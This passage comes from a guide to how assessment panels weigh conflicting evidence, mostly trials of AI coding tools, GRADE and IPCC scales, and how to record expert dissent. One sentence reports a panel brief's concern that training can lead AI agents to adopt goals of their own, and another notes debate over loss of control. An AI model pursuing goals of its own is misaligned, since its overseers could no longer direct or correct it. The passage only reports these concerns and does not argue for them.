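| Unresolved | Sound evidence points both ways, or nobody independent can run the decisive test | "Google reports that its chip-placement method outperforms others on its own chips, but outside researchers found otherwise on public designs and cannot test Google's." |
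| Replication not comparable | The replication left out something that the original claim depended on | "A 2023 study found Google's chip-placement method worse than older ones, but it omitted pre-training and so did not test the full method." |

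## Weighing conflicting results and stating the outcome

After a drafter sets aside the studies that test something else, the remaining ones often still disagree. The panel then has to decide what they show together and how far to trust that conclusion. A meta-analysis helps with the first decision by averaging the results, while GRADE and the IPCC's confidence scale help with the second. Whether AI speeds up programmers is a good test case for all three, because randomised trials have found both speedups and slowdowns.

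### Trials of AI coding tools

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, finished 56% faster than those without it. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, although GitHub's own researchers measured it on 95 developers doing a single two-hour exercise.

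*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three larger experiments in which companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) a week. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried the tool, so this figure is an estimate for those who took it up because their company offered it. The average effect across all developers offered it was smaller. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

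Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had spent an average of five years on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less because the developers knew their projects so well and the projects were large and complex. They warned readers not to generalise to other settings.

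METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. By then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

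METR believes that the missing developers and tasks made AI look less helpful than it was. This is plausible, but the developers held back tasks they expected AI to help with, and in the first trial developers' expectations of such help were wrong by more than 40 percentage points. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect has grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

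The table lists the randomised trials. For the three companies, the intervals are the published estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Trial | Population | Tools | Outcome | Effect with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-server exercise | 95 freelance developers | Early Copilot | Time to finish one program | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) |
| Microsoft | 1,746 developers, mostly in the US | Copilot, 2022–23 | Pull requests a week | 27% more (2% to 53% more) |
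| Accenture | 320 developers in Southeast Asia | Copilot, 2023 | Pull requests a week | 18% more (19% fewer to 55% more) |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 developers | Copilot, 2023 | Pull requests a week | 54% more (30% fewer to 138% more) |
| Open source, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers on familiar projects | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
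| Open source, late 2025, returning developers | 10 developers from the earlier trial | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Time per task | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Open source, late 2025, new developers | 47 developers on more varied projects | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Time per task | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is a non-randomised study that followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot CLI, two semi-autonomous coding agents, merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for differences between adopters and others. Microsoft's engineers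 already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is what agents added to those. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI.

### Why counting studies misleads

The simplest way to combine conflicting studies is to count how many are on each side, but the conclusion can depend on which results are counted. In the three company experiments and METR's first trial, three results favour AI and one does not, so a panel that counted all four would conclude that AI helps. If the panel counted only statistically significant results, it would have one gain, at Microsoft, and one loss, at METR, and would call it a draw.

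Counting significant results also penalises imprecise studies, as it does when a panel judges replications. If the true effect was 26%, an experiment as imprecise as Accenture's would have reached significance only about 28% of the time, and one as imprecise as the electronics manufacturer's only about 9%.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) show how much a count of positive results depends on which results are included. They found that studies of AI coding assistants measured productivity in too many ways for a meta-analysis, so they classified 167 reported results by direction. Of these, 106 (63%) were positive. The share was 81.5% among results reported only as a tendency, but 53.9% among those with a statistical test. Developers' impressions were positive more often than objective measurements (71.1% compared with 54.5%).

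All these results came from 27 papers, so one paper could contribute several. One contributed both a negative and a positive result, because pull requests took longer to merge but more of them merged on time. Some questionnaires also didn't separate no effect from a negative one. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed them down. Wittig and colleagues present their count as a summary of reported tendencies and warn against reading it as the size of an effect, and a panel that quoted only the 63% would leave out that warning.

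A count of findings can include the same experiment twice. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites the 26% increase from the company experiments and then, as a separate finding, increases of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. The second set appears to be an earlier estimate from two of the same experiments. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also quotes the earlier figures and notes that the original researchers stressed how imprecise those figures were.

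### Averaging results in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies. The random-effects version also allows the true effect to differ between settings and estimates how much it varies. In the formulas below, yᵢ is the result of trial i, sᵢ is its standard error, and k is the number of trials.

| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Weight each trial by its precision | wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² |
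| 2. Take a first average | m = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ |
| 3. Measure how far the trials disagree | Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − m)² |
| 4. Estimate the variance between settings | τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ), or 0 if this is negative |
| 5. Recalculate the weights | uᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) |
| 6. Calculate the pooled effect | μ = Σuᵢyᵢ / Σuᵢ |
| 7. Calculate its standard error | SE = 1/√Σuᵢ |
| 8. Calculate the 95% confidence interval | μ ± 1.96 × SE |
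| 9. Calculate the 95% prediction interval | μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²), with t taken from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom |

The confidence interval shows how precisely the trials estimate the average effect. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. A minister who wants to know what will happen in one department needs the prediction interval, but most reports give only the confidence interval.

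The trials have to be on one scale before anyone can pool them. A developer who takes 19% longer over each task finishes 84% as much work per hour (1/1.19), which is a 16% fall in output. Taking logarithms of these ratios makes a halving and a doubling equally large. Microsoft's increase of 27.38% becomes ln 1.2738 = 0.242, with a standard error of 0.1288/1.2738 = 0.101. METR's first result becomes ln(1/1.19) = −0.174, with a standard error of 0.079.

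For the three company experiments alone, Q is 0.7. That is below the 2 expected if the true effect were the same in all three, so τ² is 0. Adding METR's first trial raises Q to 13.9, against an expected 3, and τ² to 0.057.

| Trials in the pool | Average change in output (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three company experiments | +27% (+8% to +49%) | −55% to +257% |
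| The same, plus METR's first trial | +13% (−14% to +49%) | −66% to +271% |
| The same, plus both groups in METR's second trial | +10% (−6% to +29%) | −32% to +78% |

The average for the companies is 27% here and 26% in the original paper because of the logarithms. Leaving out METR's first trial turns an inconclusive average into a clearly positive one. The prediction intervals are very wide because three or four trials give little information about how much effects vary. With so few trials, even the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation for the last row also wrongly treats the results of the two METR trials as independent, although ten developers took part in both.

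Precision can also give a small study surprising influence. If the panel assumed a single true effect and stopped at step 2, METR's 16 developers would get 52% of the weight in a pool of four trials, more than thousands of company developers combined. METR compared the same people with and without AI and allowed for the difficulty of each task, which makes its estimate precise but doesn't make those 16 people more typical. In the random-effects model, their share falls to 31%.

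The panel should know about a result that Cui and colleagues left in an appendix. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot users in that experiment completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers their overall estimate of the increase from 26% to 21%. They were right to disclose this, and a panel that quotes the 26% could mention the lower figure too.

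*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies, including METR's first trial and two of the company experiments. The average person with AI did 0.33 standard deviations better than the average person without it (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). Leaving out any one study kept this estimate between 0.24 and 0.38, so the conclusion does not depend on whether METR's trial is included.

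The same paper gives the standard error (0.13) and τ² (0.22), from which step 9 produces a prediction interval of about −0.7 to 1.4. If true effects follow a normal distribution, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of new settings. The prediction interval estimates the range of true effects and is four times as wide as the confidence interval, which Maier and colleagues incorrectly describe in their methods as the expected range.

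### When to keep results apart

An average is useful only if it helps answer a question that somebody has. The three company experiments tested one tool in roughly the same period and counted the same thing, so their average describes how Copilot affected developers at large companies in 2022 and 2023. Adding METR's trial produces a figure for a mixture of 2022 autocompletion and 2025 chat-based assistants that no programmer has ever worked with.

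The studies also measured different outcomes, which the calculation above pooled by assuming that developers who save time on each task complete correspondingly more pull requests. But a developer with AI may split the same work into more pull requests, or write longer code that does nothing extra. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI. They also measured the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers used it, while Cui and colleagues measured the effect of taking it up.

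Gains may also shrink between writing code and delivering something useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which AI tools increased finished projects and releases by less than they increased commits, the small saved changes that make up a project. Many more new applications appeared, but total use of applications did not rise to match. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), coding agents raised productivity but left users with a poorer understanding of their own code, which counting pull requests would not measure. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that experiments with assigned tasks cannot show whether developers get more done in their jobs.

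Maier and colleagues' results suggest the setting matters a great deal. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure differed significantly from zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, although that gap could be due to chance. With so few studies, nobody can tell whether laboratory tasks suit AI better or the laboratory studies were just weaker. Either way, a panel that published the overall 0.33 on its own would mislead readers about all three settings.

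A panel could abuse this reasoning to avoid admitting that two studies conflict. It should therefore decide which trials belong together before it looks at their results, as with its search criteria, and report any large disagreement within a group.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but may be substantially different. Low certainty means the true effect may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is.

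A panel rates each finding separately, using all the studies that bear on it. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies normally starts with a low one. The panel lowers the rating by one level for each serious problem, or two for a very serious one. It can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if the effect grows with exposure, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

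The method might work as follows for the finding that AI tools increase programmers' output in their ordinary work. Maier and colleagues rated the company experiments as having a high risk of bias and METR's first trial as raising "some concerns".

| Reason to lower certainty | Judgement | Level after it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The main evidence comes from randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias (flaws in design or conduct) | Serious, because of the ratings above and the missing tasks in METR's second trial | Moderate |
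| Inconsistency (unexplained disagreement) | Serious, since the intervals for Microsoft and METR's first trial do not overlap | Low |
| Imprecision (too little data) | The average could be a loss or a large gain, but mostly because the trials disagree, which has already cost a level | Low |
| Publication bias (missing studies) | Statistical tests give no clear sign that studies are missing | Low |
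| Indirectness (different people, tools or outcomes) | None for the tools that the trials tested; serious for tools released since | Low for the tested tools, very low for newer ones |

Another panel could reasonably disagree with some of these judgements, but under GRADE it would have to say which ones. Adding Murphy-Hill's data on newer agents would not raise the rating, because the evidence is observational and a 24% increase isn't large by GRADE's standards, where a large effect usually means at least a doubling or halving of a risk. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared output with how intensively engineers used the tools, but a busy week could cause both heavier use and more merged code.

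Trials take months to run and publish, so nearly all evidence about the latest AI tools is indirect. A panel that applied GRADE strictly might therefore rate every finding about them very low, and readers would soon ignore the label. A panel can avoid this by first rating a finding for the tools that were tested, then explaining separately how far it might apply to newer ones. It does not need GRADE for existence claims, where one verified success is enough.

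### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

The IPCC's scale suits findings that rest on many kinds of evidence. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise confidence.

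Likelihood is a separate scale that expresses the probability of a particular outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

People often confuse the two scales. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not on the next toss. In the programming example, the calculation from Maier and colleagues' figures put the chance of a gain in a new setting at about 75%, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. But a panel should have little confidence in that 75%, because it comes from 16 estimates of mixed quality and assumes that new settings resemble the old ones. IPCC authors generally use the likelihood scale only when their confidence is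 high, so under their rules the panel would not publish the 75%.

On the confidence scale, a panel might rate the evidence on how AI affects programmers' output as medium and the agreement as low, and settle on low confidence. It could reasonably have medium confidence in the narrower finding that AI helps people finish short, self-contained programs faster, since most laboratory trials found this.

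Agreement here means agreement among studies and other lines of evidence. Even if all 40 members of the UN panel believed that AI speeds up programmers, the panel could not call the agreement high, because the trials' results conflict.

### Productivity and employment in the UN report

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that productivity gains "are clearest for well-defined tasks" and that studies have found such gains in writing, coding and consulting. It gives three references, and the one on coding is by Cui and colleagues. METR's first trial, which had been public for about a year, is not among the three.

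The panel's statement is literally true despite METR's contrary trial, because some studies did find gains. But most readers will take it as a fair picture of the research on coding. The choice of reference is also odd, because METR's trial is, if anything, the better test of well-defined tasks. METR's developers described each task in advance and spent an average of about two hours on each, whereas developers in the company experiments did whatever their jobs required. The panel could have covered METR's trial in one clause, such as "although experienced developers in a 2025 trial took longer with AI".

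The panel treats employment more openly. It twice sets the American evidence of a decline beside the Danish evidence of almost no effect, so readers can see that the results differ. But it is less careful in interpreting them. In its chapter on the economy, it cites these figures as evidence that the effects of AI on productivity are "mixed and institution-dependent". The figures are about jobs, hours and wages, though, and a company can become more productive without employing fewer people.

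The two results may not conflict, because the American fall of 15% is only for workers aged 22 to 25. If that group makes up 5% of the people in exposed occupations and nobody else's employment changed, total employment in those occupations would fall by 0.75%, which most researchers would describe as close to zero. The panel should have compared the same age group in both countries before explaining why they differ.

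### Three ways to write the finding

A panel could summarise the research on programmers in any of these ways.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Misleading | "Randomised trials show that AI makes programmers 26% more productive." |
| Accurate but vague | "Evidence on whether AI makes programmers more productive is mixed and depends on the context." |
| Accurate and useful | "In trials at three companies in 2022–23, developers who took up an AI tool for completing code finished about 26% more pull requests a week (95% interval 6% to 46%). In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer over tasks in projects they knew well when they could use AI (2% to 39%). A follow-up with late-2025 tools was inconclusive, partly because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. In early 2026, Microsoft's researchers estimated that engineers who chose to use AI agents merged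 about 24% more pull requests, but this study was not randomised. Certainty about the newest tools is very low." |

The misleading version reports a correct number from a careful study, but it generalizes from one tool to "AI", from developers at three companies to "programmers", and from a count of pull requests to productivity. It also omits the trial with the opposite result. A critic of AI who wrote "AI makes experienced programmers 19% slower" would mislead readers in the same way.

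Committees probably like sentences such as the vague version because nobody could call them wrong. But a minister who reads it doesn't learn which contexts matter, how large the effects are, or how good the studies were. It would also have been just as true in 2023 as in 2026, so the minister learns nothing about what researchers have found since.

The useful version is much longer, and a panel cannot give every finding five sentences. If space is short, the panel should keep the two conflicting results with their populations and dates, and move the intervals and the follow-up to a note. A head of department whose experienced staff maintain a large old system could then see that they have more in common with METR's developers than with the average developer at Microsoft. She would also know that the tools have changed since and that she should run her own trial before cutting any jobs.

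The wording avoids "mixed" altogether. A panel that states both results and says who took part has no need for the word.

### Dating the finding

The year of publication is often the least helpful date for a finding about AI. Cui and colleagues' experiments ran from September 2022 to December 2023. A working paper appeared in 2024 and a revised version in June 2025, and *Management Science* then published *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The UN panel's reference list gives the year as 2026. A reader who checks the list would naturally assume that the study tested recent tools, but the first experiment began before ChatGPT was released.

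A sentence that reports a result should also name the tool and say when the data were collected, because readers rarely look up references. Using the past tense helps too. "Developers took 19% longer with early-2025 tools" will still be true in ten years, but "AI slows developers down" may have been out of date within months. One of METR's participants makes a similar point in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, but he goes too far in saying that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The trial is still the best evidence on the question it studied, so it can still be cited, but in the past tense.

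Drafters should be equally wary of assuming that newer tools have larger effects. When Maier and colleagues added studies to their average in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025, it settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as models improved. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But a running average includes every earlier study, so it would rise slowly even if the effects were growing fast. METR also thinks that its own developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

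Surveys are the quickest way to learn about new tools. METR (2026) asked people how much faster AI made them around March 2026, and calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so a panel that cites such a survey should say that it measures what people believe about their speed.

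Finally, besides publishing its cut-off date, the panel should state next to the finding what kind of result would change it. For the finding on programmers, that could be a randomised trial of current agents in which developers cannot hold back tasks. The panel would then know what to revise if such a trial appeared after publication.

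## Recording disagreement among experts and deciding how much room it gets

Members of a panel can read the same studies, rate them by the same method and still disagree. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, an analysis of how the IPCC reaches agreement, cites a 2018 experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts drew quite different conclusions from identical data. A panel therefore needs a way to record disagreements it cannot resolve. It also has to decide which outside critics to mention, because a report that gives every objection equal space misleads readers.

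### Ways to record disagreement

A panel has four main options, which it can combine.

| Option | What readers learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text with a general disclaimer | What most members can accept | Readers cannot tell which claims members dispute |
| Range of views in the text | Which positions exist, and the reasons for them | A view with two supporters can look as common as one with 38 |
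| Signed minority statement | Who disagrees, about what, and why | Members have to expose themselves, and few do |
| Published distribution of individual judgements | How many members hold each view | It takes time and works only for precisely worded questions |

A general disclaimer takes the least work, because nobody has to describe the disagreement. The foreword to the IPCC's first report in 1990, which Hulme quotes, acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate" and then called the report an authoritative statement of scientists' views. Readers did not learn what the minority believed.

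The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does much the same in its July 2026 report. In the disclaimer, the panel says that no member need endorse every point and that there is "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that agreement was not unanimous. Readers can infer that most members accept most of the report, but they cannot tell how much support any particular statement has, because the panel does not say how many members had to accept a statement before it was included.

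Suppose the report makes 100 claims and each of the 40 panel members rejects five of them, for a total of 200 rejections. The disclaimer would be true whether the rejections were spread evenly, with two members rejecting each claim, or all fell on the same ten claims, with half the panel rejecting each of those.

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty described how experts can let a statement stand as their group's position even though some of them do not believe it. Outsiders then overestimate its support. He and Alfred Moore later argued, in work that Hulme summarises, that requiring consensus to protect a group's authority encourages experts to agree too early.

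The UN panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and readers might want to know who agreed with this definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that it leaves out the people who build the systems, whereas the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". Perhaps several of the panel's 40 members argued the same point and lost, or perhaps nobody raised it.

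The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to giving a range of views in its September brief on the OpenAI incident. When announcing the brief, the panel gave a "default interpretation", that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both explanations could be true, and giving both is better than giving one. The panel did not say in the announcement whether its members disagreed about which mattered more.

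Signed minority statements are much more specific, but experts seldom write them. The IPCC allows formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, and Hulme notes that they are rare. A signed statement probably takes time to write and loses its author goodwill, and opponents of the whole report can quote it. The absence of minority statements is therefore weak evidence that members agree.

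### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report mostly describes a range of views in its text, though it has done so differently in each edition. The interim report of May 2024 said that experts disagreed about how plausible it was that people would lose control of advanced AI, when this might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. It said little about the positions they held.

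The first full report, in January 2025, described three positions on the same question. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted attention paid to it because the harm could be so severe. This was more useful, since a minister could see that people in the last group might support precautions without expecting a disaster. However, the report didn't give the number of experts who held each position.

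In the 2026 edition's summary, Bengio and colleagues discuss progress to 2030 by describing possible outcomes rather than camps of experts. They write that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They give possible causes for a slowdown (shortages of data or energy) and for an acceleration (AI systems speeding up AI research), but they don't report in that passage how many experts expect each outcome.

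The 2026 edition also has a broader disclaimer than the UN panel's, under which the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, or even of the Chair. However, Bengio writes in his foreword that the team drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts. Unlike words such as "some" and "others", forecasts can show how opinion is distributed.

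### The IPCC's sea-level range in 2007

The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise are a well-known case of a consensus that left out a disputed possibility. The main table in the summary for policymakers, which RealClimate (2007) reproduces, gave a range for each of six emissions scenarios. The lowest was 18 to 38 cm by the 2090s and the highest was 26 to 59 cm. Most people who quoted the table merged these into one range of 18 to 59 cm.

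The ranges came from models of expanding seawater, melting glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. They left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start flowing into the sea much faster, though this had already begun in some places. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up, and the glaciers behind it sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Existing models could not reproduce either event. Glaciologists who study West Antarctica were in "profound debate" about how quickly it might lose its ice, according to O'Reilly (2009).

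In the chapter behind the summary, the IPCC (2007) considered three possibilities for future ice flow. For the table, it assumed that the extra flow seen from 1993 to 2003 would continue unchanged, which added about 3.5 cm over 110 years. If the flow died down instead, the projected rise would be 2 cm smaller. If it increased in step with global temperature, the upper end of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm, taking the highest scenario to between 70 and 80 cm. The IPCC stressed that it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three, yet only the first determined the numbers in the table.

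Another reason to doubt the upper end was that known causes explained only about 1.1 mm of the 1.8 mm a year that sea level rose from 1961 to 2003. The IPCC acknowledged that its projections might therefore be too low, yet the upper end for each scenario was lower than in its 2001 report. The IPCC explained that the 2001 ranges would have been similar if that report had treated uncertainty in the same way. A reader who compared the two reports could easily have concluded that scientists had ruled out the higher figures, when much of the change was due to method.

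In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the drive for agreement had hidden the most dangerous possibilities. Emphasizing consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, they wrote, and policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. Those numbers leave out processes that nobody can model well, although these may produce the worst outcomes. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, so even a small chance of rapid loss matters to a coastal city.

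Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of the article, including its suggestion that when models fail, scientists can extrapolate from observations or systematically ask experts for their estimates. Both methods were available in 2007. As a precedent, the article cites assessments of the ozone layer, which had played down chemical reactions that most researchers discounted and nearly all models omitted. Those reactions turned out to explain the ozone hole that scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985.

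Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC group responsible, and several colleagues replied in *Science*. Their letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called some of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that the group had understated the risk by pushing for consensus too early. They could point to the summary's table heading, which said that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The IPCC had also warned that "larger values cannot be excluded" (quoted in GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*) and that it could not give an upper bound. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that a qualification in prose does not make up for numbers in a prominent table.

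Solomon and her colleagues were right that the IPCC had disclosed the omission. But many readers missed the disclosure, which supports the critics on the more important point. The month after the summary came out, RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, was already explaining that the 59 cm figure was incomplete. A climate scientist interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* complained that the IPCC gave its range in one place and the limits of its models in another, so reporters and officials took the range as complete. He cited Bjørn Lomborg, who was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal.

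The critics' explanation, that consensus caused the omission, is harder to prove. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, attribute the IPCC's reluctance to project West Antarctica's future partly to new scientific information and partly to how the IPCC chose the members of its writing groups and how those members worked together. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) see a wider habit of "erring on the side of least drama", which they trace to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. Oppenheimer co-wrote both papers as well as the 2007 article, so they do not independently confirm his argument.

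Later researchers took the higher figures seriously. RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and six peer-reviewed papers concluding that the sea might rise by more than a metre by 2100. It identified one notable exception, which had been withdrawn because of numerical errors. None of this shows that the rise will exceed a metre, and in 2021 the IPCC still had low confidence in estimates of how fast Antarctica might lose ice. But the IPCC now put a figure on the possibility, saying in its summary that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

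The UN panel's projection for AI agents assumes a constant rate of progress, so it leaves out both the slowdown and the acceleration that Bengio and colleagues consider plausible. If a panel's members disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, the panel should accompany its main projection with a figure that assumes AI will, even if it can't say how likely that is.

### Asking members privately

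Structured elicitation is a way of finding out what members think before the group settles on a position. Hulme suggests that it would have been useful in the sea-level dispute. It usually has four steps:

1. Each member gets the same evidence and the same precisely worded question, and privately writes down an estimate with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the members discuss why they differ.
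3. Each member privately revises the estimate, or keeps it.
4. The facilitator combines the estimates and publishes the result, ideally with the individual figures.

Because the first estimates are private, a famous member cannot sway the others before they have thought about the question. The discussion then exposes misunderstandings, and the private revision lets people change their estimates or keep them without embarrassment.

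In this invented example, ten members estimate the chance that AI will make a country's total employment in 2032 at least 5% lower than it would otherwise be.

| Round | Individual estimates (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 5, 10, 10, 15, 30, 50, 60, 70, 75, 75 | 40% |
| After discussion | 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 70, 70, 70, 75, 75 | 40% |

The average is the same in both rounds, but the discussion has split the panel into two camps. If the panel reported only that it put the chance at 40%, it would publish a view that no member holds. A finance ministry that needs one probability for its budget, and has no reason to trust one camp over the other, could still reasonably use 40%. But it would also want to know that half the experts consider large job losses unlikely and half expect them.

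The next step is to find out what the camps disagree about. Karger and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of AI's economic effects under slower and faster AI progress. This design separates disagreement about the technology from disagreement about the economy. In the invented example, the average answers might look like this:

| Question | Low camp | High camp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 60% | 80% |
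| Chance of the job losses if progress is rapid | 10% | 85% |
| Chance of the job losses if progress is slower | 5% | 20% |
| Overall chance of the job losses | 8% | 72% |

The low camp's overall estimate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%. If this camp adopted the other's view of AI progress but kept its own view of the economy, its estimate would rise only to 9%. If it instead kept its own view of AI progress and adopted the other's view of the economy, its estimate would rise to 59%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about how employers and workers would respond to capable AI. More benchmark results would do little to settle it, so the panel should give the space to evidence about the labour market.

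Experts on AI and its effects are not necessarily good forecasters, and eliciting a precise distribution of their guesses can make those guesses look more scientific than they are. Two rounds of elicitation would also take each panel member five hours, plus the discussion, if there were ten questions and each private estimate took 15 minutes. A panel should use elicitation only for the few questions that matter most to decisions and that published evidence does not settle, not to vote on whether a study's arithmetic is right.

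### When dissent gets too much room

A panel can also exaggerate disagreement. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Scientists were far from evenly divided, so journalists who followed the professional norm of balance misrepresented the research.

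*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how tobacco companies, and later opponents of environmental regulation, used a few scientists to make settled questions look open. They did not have to win the argument, because governments had a reason to wait as long as the public thought experts still disagreed. A panel that automatically reported every published objection would be easy to exploit in this way.

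Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) tried to define when dissent harms science itself, for example by making researchers afraid to state their findings. They proposed that dissent does so if all four of these conditions hold: wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would probably have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it guards against needless costs to producers at the expense of protecting the public, and the people who risk bearing those costs are largely different from the people who risk being harmed.

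In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that such criteria cannot reliably separate harmful from useful dissent. Researchers often disagree in good faith about which standards apply and how to weigh one group's risks against another's. People in authority could also use the criteria to silence legitimate critics. They add that discrediting dissenters would not resolve the many policy disputes that are really about values.

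De Melo-Martín and Intemann have the better argument for a panel's purposes, because a panel only has to decide whether a criticism would help readers judge a claim, not whether the critic is harmful. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are still a useful warning about some AI cases, such as when researchers paid by a developer use a poorly designed study to deny that the developer's model could help someone build a weapon. The conditions fit badly when a critic doubts that a product is as good as its maker says, because wrongly rejecting the maker's claim might lose the company sales but would seldom do the public severe harm.

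### How disagreement affects trust

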